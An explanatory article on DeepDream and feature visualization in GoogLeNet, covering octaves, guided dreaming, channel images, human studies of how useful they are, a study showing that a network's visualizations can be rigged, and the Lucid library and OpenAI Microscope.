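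A run at full size only would therefore cover the sky with small patterns of similar size. TensorFlow's DeepDream tutorial describes the same problem in a run without octaves, and adds that the result is noisy and low in resolution. With octaves, the smaller versions of the image establish the large shapes, and the larger versions add finer patterns. An eye from the first octave may have a smaller eye inside it by the fourth.

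The code must carry these shapes from one size to the next without blurring the photograph. Enlarging the finished 210×373 picture to full size would make everything in it soft, including the clouds. Starting each octave from the untouched photograph would lose the earlier work. So the code separates what the network has added, which it calls the detail, from the photograph underneath:

detail = finished picture − photograph at that size

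DeepDream enlarges only the detail it has produced, then adds it to the next larger copy of the photograph. If a pixel in the small photograph was 120 and has become 131, the detail there is 11. If the corresponding pixel in the next copy is 118, the next octave starts from 118 + 11 = 129. The photograph keeps its full sharpness because enlarging softens only the added detail, which the next ten steps can correct.

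The TensorFlow version uses different steps but gives the same result. It stores the fine texture that each copy of the photograph lost when it was shrunk, enlarges the whole dream picture, and adds the texture back. Enlarging a sum is the same as enlarging its parts and adding them, so both versions produce the photograph plus the enlarged dream detail.

The ratio of 1.4 has lasted longer than the other settings. Keras' *Deep Dream*, an example for another programming library, also uses it, but with three octaves of 20 steps each. The example runs on Inception V3, a successor of GoogLeNet, and maximizes four layers at once, with the highest layer weighted two and a half times as heavily as the lowest. Its layer names resemble GoogLeNet's but refer to Inception V3, so "mixed4" is not one of GoogLeNet's layers 4a to 4e.

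### Choosing a lower or higher layer

The choice of layer changes the picture more than any other setting. Mordvintsev and colleagues ran the sky photograph twice, changing only the layer from inception_4c/output to inception_3b/5x5_reduce. As in the June examples, the higher layer produced complex features and the lower one produced simple textures. They wrote that these textures gave the sky "an impressionist feeling".

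A unit in 3b/5x5_reduce can respond to a patch of at most 59 by 59 pixels, a fifth as wide as the patch for a unit in 4c. In the largest octave, a patch that size can hold a swirl or a bit of fur but hardly a whole animal. The 3b unit also comes after only one inception module, so the network has had fewer layers to combine edges into parts and parts into objects.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two layers also differ in width. 3b/5x5_reduce has only 32 channels, according to the list of layers in *Neural synthesis, feature visualization, and DeepDream notes*, a tutorial that builds on the TensorFlow version. The four branches of 4c have 128, 256, 64 and 64, for a total of 512. Some of the variety in the 4c picture may come from having 16 times as many channels. A fairer test would use inception_3b/output, which has 480.

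Users can also change the objective. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested maximizing several layers together or only some of a layer's activations, and the same loop can maximize a single channel.

### Zooming into the output

The "dreams" in the June post came from running the method on its own output. The notebook does this in a loop of 100 rounds. Each round makes a DeepDream picture, saves it as a frame, cuts 5% off the height and width, and enlarges the rest to the original size. Played in order, the frames look like an endless zoom into the picture. Each picture takes 40 steps, so the full loop takes 4,000 and is far slower than making a single picture.

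After 14 rounds, the picture shows only the central half of the original photograph's width and height. After 100 rounds, that fraction is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so the whole frame has grown out of a patch of roughly 3 by 6 pixels, and everything visible in it has come from the network.

The zoom also keeps the loop from getting stuck. *Neural synthesis, feature visualization, and DeepDream notes* explains that if the picture didn't change between rounds, each round would only repeat or intensify the features already there. Enlarging the picture spreads out existing patterns and makes room for new ones. Shifting or slightly rotating it between rounds also works.

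Mordvintsev and colleagues noticed that some patterns came up more often than others, which they called "suggestive of basins of attraction". A basin of attraction is a set of starting points that all lead to the same end. If they were right, very different patches of an image turn into the same few creatures. Their observation was an impression, since they didn't count the patterns.

### Guiding the dream with a second image

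The team used guided dreaming to address this repetition. The user supplies a second image, the guide, and the code amplifies features that the guide also contains. In the notebook's example, the guide is a photograph of flowers and the layer is inception_3b/output. An earlier copy of *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* lacks guided dreaming, so the team must have added it later.

At each position on the layer's grid, the 480 channels give a list of 480 activations. Call the list at position p of the picture xₚ, and the list at position q of the guide y_q. The code compares every position in the picture with every position in the guide by taking the dot product, which multiplies the two lists channel by channel and adds up the results. For each position in the picture it keeps only the best match. The objective is the sum of those matches:

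G = Σₚ max_q (xₚ · y_q)

The gradient for xₚ is the matching list y_q. In ordinary DeepDream, the activations push themselves. Here the guide's activations do the pushing.

In a layer with just two channels, one for fur and one for petals, a patch of cloud might have activations (3, 1). Ordinary DeepDream pushes the two channels by 3 and 1, so the cloud grows fur. If a guide image has two positions, with activations (0, 4) and (1, 2), their dot products with the cloud are 3 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4 and 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Guided DeepDream uses the position with the larger dot product, which is the second, so it pushes fur by 1 and petals by 2. The cloud then turns mainly into petals, although the network detected more fur in it.

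A weakness of the dot product is that it can favor strong activations in the guide over closer matches. In the example, if the guide's first position were (0, 6), its product would be 6 and it would be chosen, even though it has no fur in common with the cloud.

*Informing Artificial Intelligence Generative Techniques using Cognitive Theories of Human Creativity* (2018) reports that guided pictures tend to pick up shapes and textures from the guide that resemble their own. Some of that work instead used an objective that reduces the distance between the two sets of activations. The results were "tamer" and kept more of the guide's look. This makes sense because the distance objective stops changing the picture once the activations are equal, whereas the dot product keeps rewarding larger activations.

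Mordvintsev and colleagues valued guided dreaming because it changes the style of a picture without requiring a different training set. Before guided dreaming, the main way to get something other than GoogLeNet's usual animals was to load a network trained on different data.

### Why there are so many dogs

The animals that appear are very often dogs because ImageNet includes many dog breeds. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organizers' account of the contest, reports that breeds replaced 90 other classes in 2012. The total is 120, so about 30 must have been on the list already. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118 breeds, probably because it leaves out wolves, foxes and wild dogs.

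Dogs make up 12% of the dataset's classes. This figure is often quoted as their share of the whole dataset, but their share of the photographs may be lower. Russakovsky and colleagues list 1,281,167 training photographs, with between 732 and 1,300 in each class, so the 120 breeds account for between about 88,000 and 156,000 photographs, or 7% to 12%. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) asks whether such a selection captures human experience or only the perspective of dog owners.

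Dogs make up about a tenth of the classes, but that alone doesn't explain why they appear in so many of the pictures. Many other classes are household objects, which are rare in DeepDream images. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* suggests that the objects have too little in common. Birds all have eyes and beaks, while a soccer ball, a saxophone and an umbrella share almost nothing. This reasoning applies even more strongly to dogs, because a detector for wet noses or floppy ears is useful for dozens of breeds. Training is therefore likely to produce many such detectors, along with finer ones that tell a husky from a malamute. When a layer has many dog detectors, a random patch of cloud is more likely to activate one faintly, and the feedback loop then amplifies that response.

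Rhizome found a possible reason why the pictures contain mostly faces. One team in the 2012 contest had written that dogs' bodies are "highly deformable", so their heads are the parts a program can detect most reliably. That team built a separate detector for eyes and noses, which GoogLeNet didn't have. But a network that learns from the same photographs has the same problem, because a dog's face changes shape much less than its body does from pose to pose.

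The training data are also a better explanation for the dogs than a quirk of one training run. Google's TensorFlow version uses a GoogLeNet that was trained separately on ImageNet and has different weights. Its pictures differ from the Caffe version's, according to the notebook that izgzhen copied, but they also fill up with dogs and other animals.

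## How to visualize one channel instead of a whole layer

A DeepDream picture mixes everything a layer detects. The notebook's default layer, 4c, has 512 channels, and when a dog appears in a cloud, you can't tell which of them respond to dogs. To study the network, researchers need a separate image for each channel. Mordvintsev published a way to make such images in 2016, in the TensorFlow notebook that also contains Google's newer version of DeepDream.

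### The 2016 notebook

The notebook, in the copy that izgzhen posted, starts from a nearly uniform gray image of 224 by 224 pixels, with a little random noise. There is no photograph underneath to influence the result. The objective is the average activation of one channel over all N positions of its grid:

M = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N

The gradient of M with respect to each activation is 1/N, so every position gets the same push. DeepDream pushes each activation in proportion to its size, which would barely change a gray image in which the chosen channel detects nothing.

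The notebook's example is channel 139 of the layer mixed4d_3x3_bottleneck_pre_relu. This layer is the 1×1 convolution in module 4d that reduces the number of channels before the 3×3 filters, and the notebook reads its output before ReLU. Suppose the channel's value on the gray image is −2. If a small change to the pixels raises it to −1.9, the output after ReLU stays at 0, so the gradient is zero and the optimizer has no direction to follow. Before ReLU, the same change counts as a gain of 0.1.

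Twenty steps of this produced the beginnings of a pattern. Mordvintsev then added octaves, but the images still consisted mostly of high frequencies, the fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. Blurring the image slightly at every step would have suppressed them but required more steps. He instead strengthened the low frequencies in the gradient with a Laplacian pyramid, a standard way of splitting an image into levels of detail.

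The code blurs the gradient, shrinks it by half, enlarges it again and subtracts the result from the original gradient, which leaves the finest detail. It repeats this on the shrunken copy until it has four levels of detail and a coarse remainder. Then it divides each level by the typical size of its values and adds the levels together. If the typical size is 1 at the finest level and 0.01 at the coarsest, a step without this division changes the fine speckle 100 times as much as the broad shapes. With the division, both change equally. Ten steps per octave were now enough to produce a smooth image in a few seconds on a graphics processor.

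The same notebook also applies channel 139 to a photograph and calls the result "the flower dream", so the channel presumably responds to flowers. Maximizing the sum of two channels often gives a mixture of their patterns. Mordvintsev also linked to complete galleries for GoogLeNet and for VGG16, a version of the network that came second in the 2014 contest.

### Neuron, channel, layer or class

In November 2017, Christopher Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert turned these experiments into a general method in *Feature Visualization*. The paper lists five objectives, which differ only in which numbers the optimizer is set to increase. In the formulas below, x and y give a position on the grid, z is a channel, k is a class, and a colon means every value of that index.

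| Objective | What the optimizer raises | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | layer[x, y, z] | One channel at one position |
| Channel | layer[:, :, z] | One channel at every position |
| Layer (DeepDream) | layer[:, :, :]² | Whatever the layer already detects |
| Class score | pre_softmax[k] | Evidence for a class |
| Class probability | softmax[k] | A class in comparison with the others |

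Most of the article's images use the channel objective, which rewards a pattern at every position, so the image tends to fill with copies of it. In the later layers, where a pattern can be a whole object, the neuron objective often gives a clearer picture because it rewards the pattern at only one position.

For visualizing classes, *Feature Visualization* prefers maximizing the raw score to maximizing the probability, as Simonyan and colleagues did in 2013. They explained that a class's probability can also be raised by lowering the scores of other classes. *Feature Visualization* adds that the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, may simply be hard to optimize through. A mathematical trick that makes this easier did not produce better images.

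### Optimizing waves instead of pixels

Without further constraints, all of these objectives produce noise, even with a carefully chosen step size. Researchers had tried many remedies by 2017. Penalizing differences between neighboring pixels removes noise but also weakens real edges. Generative models, which learn to produce realistic images, gave the most lifelike results, but nobody can be sure whether a feature in those images comes from the network under study or from the generative model.

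*Feature Visualization* instead changes which numbers the optimizer controls. Any image can be written in the Fourier basis, as a sum of waves ranging from slow ones that shade the whole picture to fast ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Slow waves are much stronger than fast ones in photographs, so the method scales each wave by its typical strength in photographs and lets the optimizer adjust the scaled numbers.

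Let s be a wave's typical strength and c the number that the optimizer controls. The wave's strength in the image is then

w = s · c

If the activation rises at a rate R when w increases, it rises at a rate of s · R when c increases. An ordinary gradient step of size η changes c by η · s · R, and therefore changes the wave by

Δw = η · s² · R

Suppose s is 1 for a slow wave and 0.01 for a fast one. If R is the same for both, the fast wave grows 10,000 times more slowly. Adam, the optimizer Olah and his coauthors used, reduces this difference because it divides each number's step by the recent size of its gradient. That cancels roughly one factor of s, so the fast wave grows about 100 times more slowly.

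High-frequency detail can still build up if the gradient consistently reinforces it, so sharp edges remain clearer than they do under blurring. Noise that receives only small, inconsistent updates grows too slowly to dominate the image.

Colors need a separate correction because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together in photographs. The team measured this correlation in the training photographs and had the optimizer adjust three color directions that vary independently.

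The three researchers couldn't tell whether the new basis only speeds up the optimization or also leads it to different images. Ordinary optimization kept improving when they ran it for far longer, which suggests it was just slow. But the new basis seemed to reduce the noise even when they switched off every other method of reducing it.

The Fourier method grew out of Mordvintsev's earlier work. According to the article's contribution notes, he discovered that normalizing the gradient's frequencies had "a radical effect". Olah then reinterpreted this as optimization in a different basis, and the two tried several ways of describing images. All the experiments used code based on Mordvintsev's, some of which was already public, and the article cites his 2016 notebook. The three later refined this code into the Lucid library.

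### The published recipe

*Feature Visualization* gives its settings in full. The optimizer is Adam with a learning rate of 0.05, and it takes 2,560 steps, 64 times as many as a default DeepDream run. At each step, the code changes the image in the following order before it computes the gradient:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, so that its edges cause fewer artifacts.
2. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
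3. Scale it by a factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

Scaling and rotation alone allow 55 combinations. Most of them misalign a speckle that raises the activation only when its pixels line up exactly with the filters, but an eye still looks like an eye after a three-degree rotation. Optimization therefore favors patterns that still raise the activation after small changes.

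### Every channel from 3a to 5b

Schubert used the method to make an appendix with an image of each of the 5,488 channels in GoogLeNet's nine inception modules, from 3a to 5b. Anyone could then look up a channel without running code.

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes how the images change with depth. Layer 3a contains small textures. Parts of objects begin to appear in 4a, and 4b has a channel for billiard balls and one for trees between sky and ground. The appendix recommends starting with 4c, which has channels for wheels, palm trees and dogs on leashes. The images become less readable near the end of the network, and in 5b they are mostly "nonsensical collages".

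Even a clear image can suggest the wrong label. Channel 143 of mixed4a produced an image with two eyes and downward curves, as if the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and his coauthors then optimized several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but they all had a fur texture, suggesting that the channel responded to fur. The photographs that activated the channel supported this reading, including one of a spoon whose texture and color resembled dog fur.

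To measure how different two images are, the program builds a table for each image, with one entry for every pair of channels i and j:

G_ij = Σ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

The sum runs over all positions, so an entry is large when the two channels are active in the same places, wherever those places are. Moving a patch of fur from left to right leaves the table almost unchanged, so the optimizer has to produce a different kind of pattern to increase the reward. *Feature Visualization* warns that this can add features, such as eyes, that have nothing to do with the channel.

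### Channel 55 of mixed4e

The varied images for channel 55 of mixed4e, written mixed4e:55, showed that the channel responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Researchers call such a channel polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things.

Some odd combinations in the same layer have a visual explanation. One channel responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros, which have a similar shape. The resemblance between a fox's face and the body of a car is harder to see. Someone who labeled mixed4e:55 a cat detector would misunderstand every later calculation in which a car activates it.

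*Feature Visualization* concludes from such examples that channels may not be the right units for understanding a network. An alternative is to combine channels, since the optimizer can maximize a weighted sum of activations as easily as a single activation. Random combinations often gave interpretable images, but less often than single channels, and Olah and his coauthors had almost no idea how to choose meaningful combinations.

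A common explanation for polysemantic channels is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has channels, so features share channels. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) describes sparse autoencoders as the dominant remedy. These are small additional networks trained on the activations to find combinations of channels that each represent one thing.

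### Do the images help people predict activations?

If an image shows what a channel responds to, people who have seen it should be able to predict which photographs will activate the channel. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet, using images made by the 2017 method, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020).

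In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it very little. These reference images were either optimized or taken from ImageNet. The participant then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, which had been intended only as a baseline. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

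In a further experiment, 23 people scored 72% with optimized images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than people without training in the field. Borowski and colleagues also checked whether published examples are unusually clear. People scored slightly higher on channels picked for being easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The best-looking examples in the 2017 article therefore don't seem to have given a false impression of the rest.

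The comparison may have given photographs an unfair advantage as references, because the participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that such explanations are mainly meant to predict how a network behaves on natural images. This is a fair reply for someone who wants to predict activations. It is less relevant to a researcher who wants to know whether a channel detects dogs or grass, because a photograph of a dog on a lawn leads to the right prediction either way.

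Colin and colleagues found a different problem with this kind of test. They ran trials of the same design on two newer networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the channel. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on the other, apparently because the weakly activating images let them rule out one answer.

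Elimination may account for some of the 82% and the 92%, but it can't explain the whole gap between them. When Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy was still higher with photographs (73%) than with synthetic images (about 65%).

### Testing the claim about causes

The main argument for optimized images was that they separate causes from things that merely occur alongside them. The 2020 experiment didn't test this directly. Olah was among those who commented on it, and he and others prompted the next experiment, according to the project page of *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

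In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel, made two copies of each, and covered part of each copy with a square of 90 by 90 pixels. In one copy, the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other, as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. For example, someone who knew that the channel responded to a dog's eyes would choose the copy in which the eyes were visible.

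The experiments involved more than 12,000 trials, 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers. Each crowdworker saw only one kind of reference image.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Optimized images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and optimized images | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

Optimized images helped by only seven percentage points and had no advantage over photographs. Showing both kinds together, as advocates of feature visualization recommend, did no better than showing either kind alone.

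The test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference. People who saw no references already got 60% right, perhaps by assuming that the main object in the photograph mattered, and the best result was only a little higher. A square that covers a dog's eyes may also cover much of its face. Still, if optimized images reveal causes, they should have given people a clear advantage here, and Zimmermann and colleagues didn't find one.

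### Images that can be faked

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) rigged GoogLeNet so that its visualizations show something false, by adding a small circuit to its last layer.

Their example combines a unit F that responds to feathers with a unit D that responds to donuts. A separate classifier, E, examines the input and outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image that someone is optimizing. This is an easy distinction, because the optimization starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. With a large constant k, the circuit amounts to

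B = ReLU(D − k · E)

C = ReLU(F − k · (1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1. The large constant pushes B below zero, ReLU sets it to 0, and A equals F, which responds to feathers. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C becomes 0 and A equals D, which produces an image of a donut. In a variant, visualizing the units produced the Mona Lisa.

The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. When Geirhos and colleagues manipulated every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

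They also manipulated a ResNet's visualizations without using a classifier. They added filters that stay inactive until the activation exceeds anything that occurs on natural images, and all 512 channels of one layer then produced nearly the same visualization. This works because optimized images often activate a channel far more than any photograph does. For example, *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports that, in a model that predicts brain activity, an optimized image raised the predicted response of a face-selective area about four times as much as a portrait photograph did. The paper cautions that this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

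Rigging requires access to the network, and Geirhos and colleagues admit that it may rarely happen. It would matter if a regulator used visualizations to inspect a company's model. Nobody has suggested that the copies of GoogLeNet researchers use have been tampered with, so it is more important to know whether the images are misleading in an ordinary network.

### Different paths through the network

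Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unmodified GoogLeNet processes photographs and optimized images. They used the classes in the last layer, where it is known what each unit should detect. At every earlier layer, they measured how similar the activations were for two images of the same class, such as two cats, and for images of different classes, such as a cat and an airplane. They then made the same measurement between photographs of cats and the optimized image for "cat".

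The results are on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimized images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, the optimized cat image was about as similar to photographs of real cats as a photograph of an airplane was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

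Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". That conclusion goes further than their experiment, which covered images of classes. Most research on GoogLeNet uses images of channels in the middle of the network, which have fewer layers before them. Optimized images also have strange colors and repeated parts, so we should expect some difference in the early layers. The low scores in the middle layers are harder to dismiss, because those layers are supposed to detect parts of objects such as paws and ears.

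Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what can be predicted from the images that activate a unit most and least. If those two activations are 1 and 0, a guess of 0.5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 0.5. No rule based on the two images and their activations can guarantee a smaller maximum error for neural networks in general, because another network always exists that has the same two extremes and behaves differently in between. The Hacker News reader who brought up the cosine in 2015 had made the same point informally.

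The proof rules out a guarantee, but the images may still be useful for the networks people actually train. Borowski's participants did much better than chance with them, at least on photographs from the two ends of the range. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the images for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

### Replies and newer methods

Supporters of feature visualization can answer the charge of overselling by pointing out that they never proposed using the images alone. *Feature Visualization* states that the method by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and its appendix advises readers to check the images against photographs. This doesn't establish how much the optimized images add to the photographs, and the occlusion test found no measurable benefit.

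*Feature Accentuation* (2024) responds more constructively by changing the method. It starts from a photograph instead of noise and strengthens a single feature in it, much as the 2016 notebook did with its flowers. The paper reports that the network processes the resulting images along a natural circuit, which addresses the objection about different paths. However, each image explains only a channel's response to one photograph, not what the channel detects in general.

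*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real photographs instead of maximizing a channel's activation. The program collects photographs that activate the channel, records how strongly channels in earlier layers respond to them, and searches for an image with a similar distribution of activations. An image with forty eyes no longer scores well, because the photographs don't activate an eye detector in forty places. The program also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the target channel. Otherwise the image for a channel that detects animals' ears might be full of grass, since animals in photographs often stand on it.

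VITAL's images are much easier to recognize. Görgün and colleagues made class images for a ResNet and had a separate model, CLIP, identify them. CLIP named the right class for 6.7% of the images made with the 2017 method and 66.6% of those made with VITAL, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. In a study of 58 people, descriptions of VITAL's images also came much closer to the correct class.

Recognizable images aren't necessarily more faithful. VITAL takes its targets from photographs, so it may bring back the accidental associations that optimization was meant to avoid, and the weighting may remove only some of them. Görgün and colleagues measured how well people and models could identify the images, not how well the images help predict when a channel will respond. They also didn't test GoogLeNet.

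Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with harder tasks. Participants saw an optimized image, nine photographs and heatmaps showing where a feature responded. They then either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond or described the feature in their own words. The study analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people, on features from six newer networks. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the networks' median scores ranged from 71 to 86. Because everyone saw all three kinds of evidence, the scores don't show how much the optimized images contributed. Participants were most confident when describing features from DINOv2, the network with the lowest score on the clicking task.

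## How Lucid and OpenAI Microscope made GoogLeNet the standard example

By the end of 2017, anyone could look up a picture of every channel in GoogLeNet's inception modules, but to make new pictures, people had to adapt Mordvintsev's notebook or write their own code. Google removed most of that work on March 6, 2018, when it released Lucid, a library that grew out of DeepDream. Christopher Olah and Arvind Satyanarayan announced it in a Google blog post, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which shares its title with a Distill article published the same day.

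Two years later OpenAI, where Olah and Ludwig Schubert worked by then, released Microscope, a website of ready-made visualizations. Both tools covered several networks, but newcomers' first example was nearly always GoogLeNet.

### One channel in three lines of code

The tutorial for Lucid describes the library as "a kind of spiritual successor to DeepDream" that is flexible enough for many kinds of interpretability research. It ran in Colab, Google's service for running notebooks in a web browser, with a free graphics processor. DeepDream's first users had to install Caffe, while Lucid's only had to open a page and click a button. After some setup, the tutorial needs three lines to visualize a channel:

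```
model = models.InceptionV1()
model.load_graphdef()
render.render_vis(model, "mixed4a_pre_relu:476")
```

The first line chooses the network, and the second loads its structure and trained weights. The third names a layer and a channel, separated by a colon, and makes the image. The other settings have defaults based on the 2017 recipe, but with 512 steps instead of 2,560.

Users can separately change the objective, how the code represents the image (as pixels or as waves), and the random transformations applied at each step. The tutorial tries several sets of transformations on channel 476 and prints the average activation the channel reaches in each run.

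| Transformations | Score after 512 steps |
|---|---|
| Default set | 1,151 |
| Stronger shifts, scaling and rotation | 1,196 |
| Shifts of up to 2 pixels only | 1,853 |
| None | 2,420 |

The run that does nothing to discourage noise gets the highest score, so a higher score doesn't mean a clearer picture. Scores are more informative when runs differ only in how the image is represented. On another channel, an image represented as plain pixels reached 809, while one represented as waves with corrected colors reached 1,191 in the same number of steps. This fits the suspicion in *Feature Visualization* that ordinary optimization is slow.

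Objectives can also be added together. Channels 476 and 465 reached 1,151 and 1,785 in separate images, a total of 2,936. A single image optimized for both reached a combined 2,312, 79% of that total, presumably because the two patterns have to share the same pixels.

### Twenty-seven networks and one default

Lucid could always work with networks other than GoogLeNet. From version 0.3, its model zoo offered 27 vision networks through the same commands. The notebook that introduces the zoo first stresses the need to try experiments on multiple models, then uses Inception V4, a later relative of GoogLeNet, as its example.

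But Lucid's tutorial and the notebook that reproduces results from *Feature Visualization* both load InceptionV1. The tutorial installs version 0.2.3 of the library and the notebook installs 0.0.5, both from before the model zoo was expanded. A beginner who wanted one of the added networks had to change the version, then find the names of its layers, such as "InceptionV4/InceptionV4/Mixed_6b/concat" in the zoo's own example.

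The beginner then had to find a channel worth looking at. The Inception V4 example uses channel 0, apparently because it comes first. For GoogLeNet, the *Feature Visualization* notebook for Lucid lists a dozen channels with short labels such as "bird beaks", "shoulders" and "large fluffy", and the tutorial links to the full catalog of pictures from 3a to 5b. Someone using GoogLeNet could choose a channel by its picture and check that the code reproduced that picture.

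Teaching material by other people helped spread GoogLeNet as the default. KDnuggets' *OpenAI Open Sources Microscope and the Lucid Library to Visualize Neurons* (2020) copies the tutorial's code unchanged, including channels 476 and 465. It also credits OpenAI with releasing Lucid, which Google had released two years earlier.

The first example in the README for Lucent, a version of Lucid for the PyTorch framework, loads InceptionV1 and visualizes mixed4a:476. A later Lucent tutorial loads a different trained copy of GoogLeNet, from PyTorch's own collection, but still visualizes channel 476 of the same module. Because the two copies have different weights, channel 476 no longer corresponds to the pattern shown in Lucid's tutorial. The number was most likely copied from the earlier example.

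In these cases, tutorial writers copied one another, as programmers had copied the DeepDream notebook in 2015. Researchers may have chosen GoogLeNet for the same reason, but that is inferred from how convenient the default was, not shown by these cases, and there are at least two other explanations.

Lucid's makers chose GoogLeNet on its merits. The Distill article *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) uses it "because its neurons seem unusually semantically meaningful" and adds that the team was investigating why. The article also provides code for trying the techniques on other networks. If GoogLeNet's channels really are easier to understand, researchers might have settled on it even if the tutorial had loaded a different network, and its status as the default would be as much a result of its popularity as a cause.

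The other explanation is that people who want to test a published finding need the network it came from. Borowski and colleagues had this reason to use GoogLeNet in their experiments on whether feature visualizations help people, regardless of which network Lucid loaded first.

The default probably mattered most to students and outsiders who learned the method from Lucid, and least to Olah's team, because the team had worked with GoogLeNet since 2015 and wrote the tutorial itself. A better test would compare the networks chosen by people who learned from these notebooks with those chosen by people who wrote their own code.

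### What Microscope added

Lucid made it easy to produce a picture, but each one still took time. Microscope, which OpenAI released in April 2020, provided pictures made in advance. OpenAI described it as a collection of visualizations of "every significant layer and neuron" in a small set of networks. OpenAI compared these networks to biology's model organisms, the few species, such as fruit flies, that many laboratories study in detail so that they can build on each other's results.

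Microscope users chose a location in a network and a technique for examining it. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Microscope To Better Understand Neural Networks* quotes the site's comparison of the location to where you point a microscope and the technique to the lens. Some techniques work only at certain locations. For example, feature visualization applies to a single unit (a channel) but not to the whole layer containing it.

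Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) lists four techniques:

- feature visualization
- DeepDream
- dataset examples, the pieces of training photographs that activate a unit most
- synthetic tuning curves, which plot a unit's response to a series of artificial test patterns

OpenAI Microscope put optimized images and photographs on one site, which made it easier to check one against the other, as the appendix to *Feature Visualization* recommends.

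OpenAI's announcement opens with eight "model organisms" but later says that the initial release includes nine networks, without explaining the difference. Synced and InfoQ reported eight, while VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* reported nine. The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) gives eight, then quotes OpenAI's figure of nine.

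Together, these reports name four of the networks: AlexNet, a copy of AlexNet trained on places, GoogLeNet and ResNet v2. VGG19 was probably a fifth. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), published the month before Microscope's release, compared similar detectors in AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG19 and a 50-layer ResNet v2, and linked the pictures to Microscope. The pictures of GoogLeNet's curve detectors linked to the exact channels, such as number 379 in 3b, but those from the other three networks linked only to Microscope's general list of models.

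OpenAI gave three reasons for building the site. The first was that looking up a picture of a channel took seconds, while generating one took minutes. The team called this quick feedback essential to its discovery of high-low frequency detectors, channels that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. Browsing thousands of pictures is a good way to find channels like these, which nobody had expected and so would not have looked for.

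Computing time was another reason. Systematically visualizing a network can take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor. At one minute per picture, visualizing the 5,488 channels in GoogLeNet's modules with a single technique would take 91 hours. OpenAI ran the visualizations once and invited others to reuse the results.

The site also gave every channel its own link. A reader who doubted a claim about a channel could open the link to check it. The link also showed which network the claim was about, which could otherwise be unclear. OpenAI joked about this confusion, asking which of the "five versions of InceptionV1" a discussion referred to. As with Lucid, researchers who used the same networks as everyone else benefited most, since the site had no catalog or links for a network someone had just trained.

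### Testing the car detector

As an example of a claim others could check, OpenAI imagined a researcher speculating that channel 447 of module 4c (usually written 4c:447) is a car detector built from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). Showing that 4c:447 detects cars requires different evidence from showing that it is built from the other two channels.

To check the first part, what each channel detects, a reader would open the three channels in Microscope and look at the optimized images and the photographs. If 4b:373 is a wheel detector, the photographs should show wheels in the places that activate it, on bicycles as well as cars. If plates, clocks or other round objects also activate it, that would suggest the label is too narrow. For 4c:447, the reader would look for photographs in which something other than a car activates the channel. The photographs that activate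 a channel most strongly can still miss a second, weaker response, such as the response to flowers in the dog-face channel of Yosinski's network.

The phrase "built from" refers to weights, which pictures can't show. Olah and colleagues link these channels to a separate weight explorer for GoogLeNet. They report that the car detector responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, the arrangement expected for a car.

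The first three branches of inception module 4c have 128, 256 and 64 channels, and numbering starts at 0, so channel 447 is the last channel of the 5×5 branch. Its connection to the wheel detector is therefore a grid of 25 weights, one for each relative position. One step on the grid is 16 pixels in the image, so the bottom row is 32 pixels below the center.

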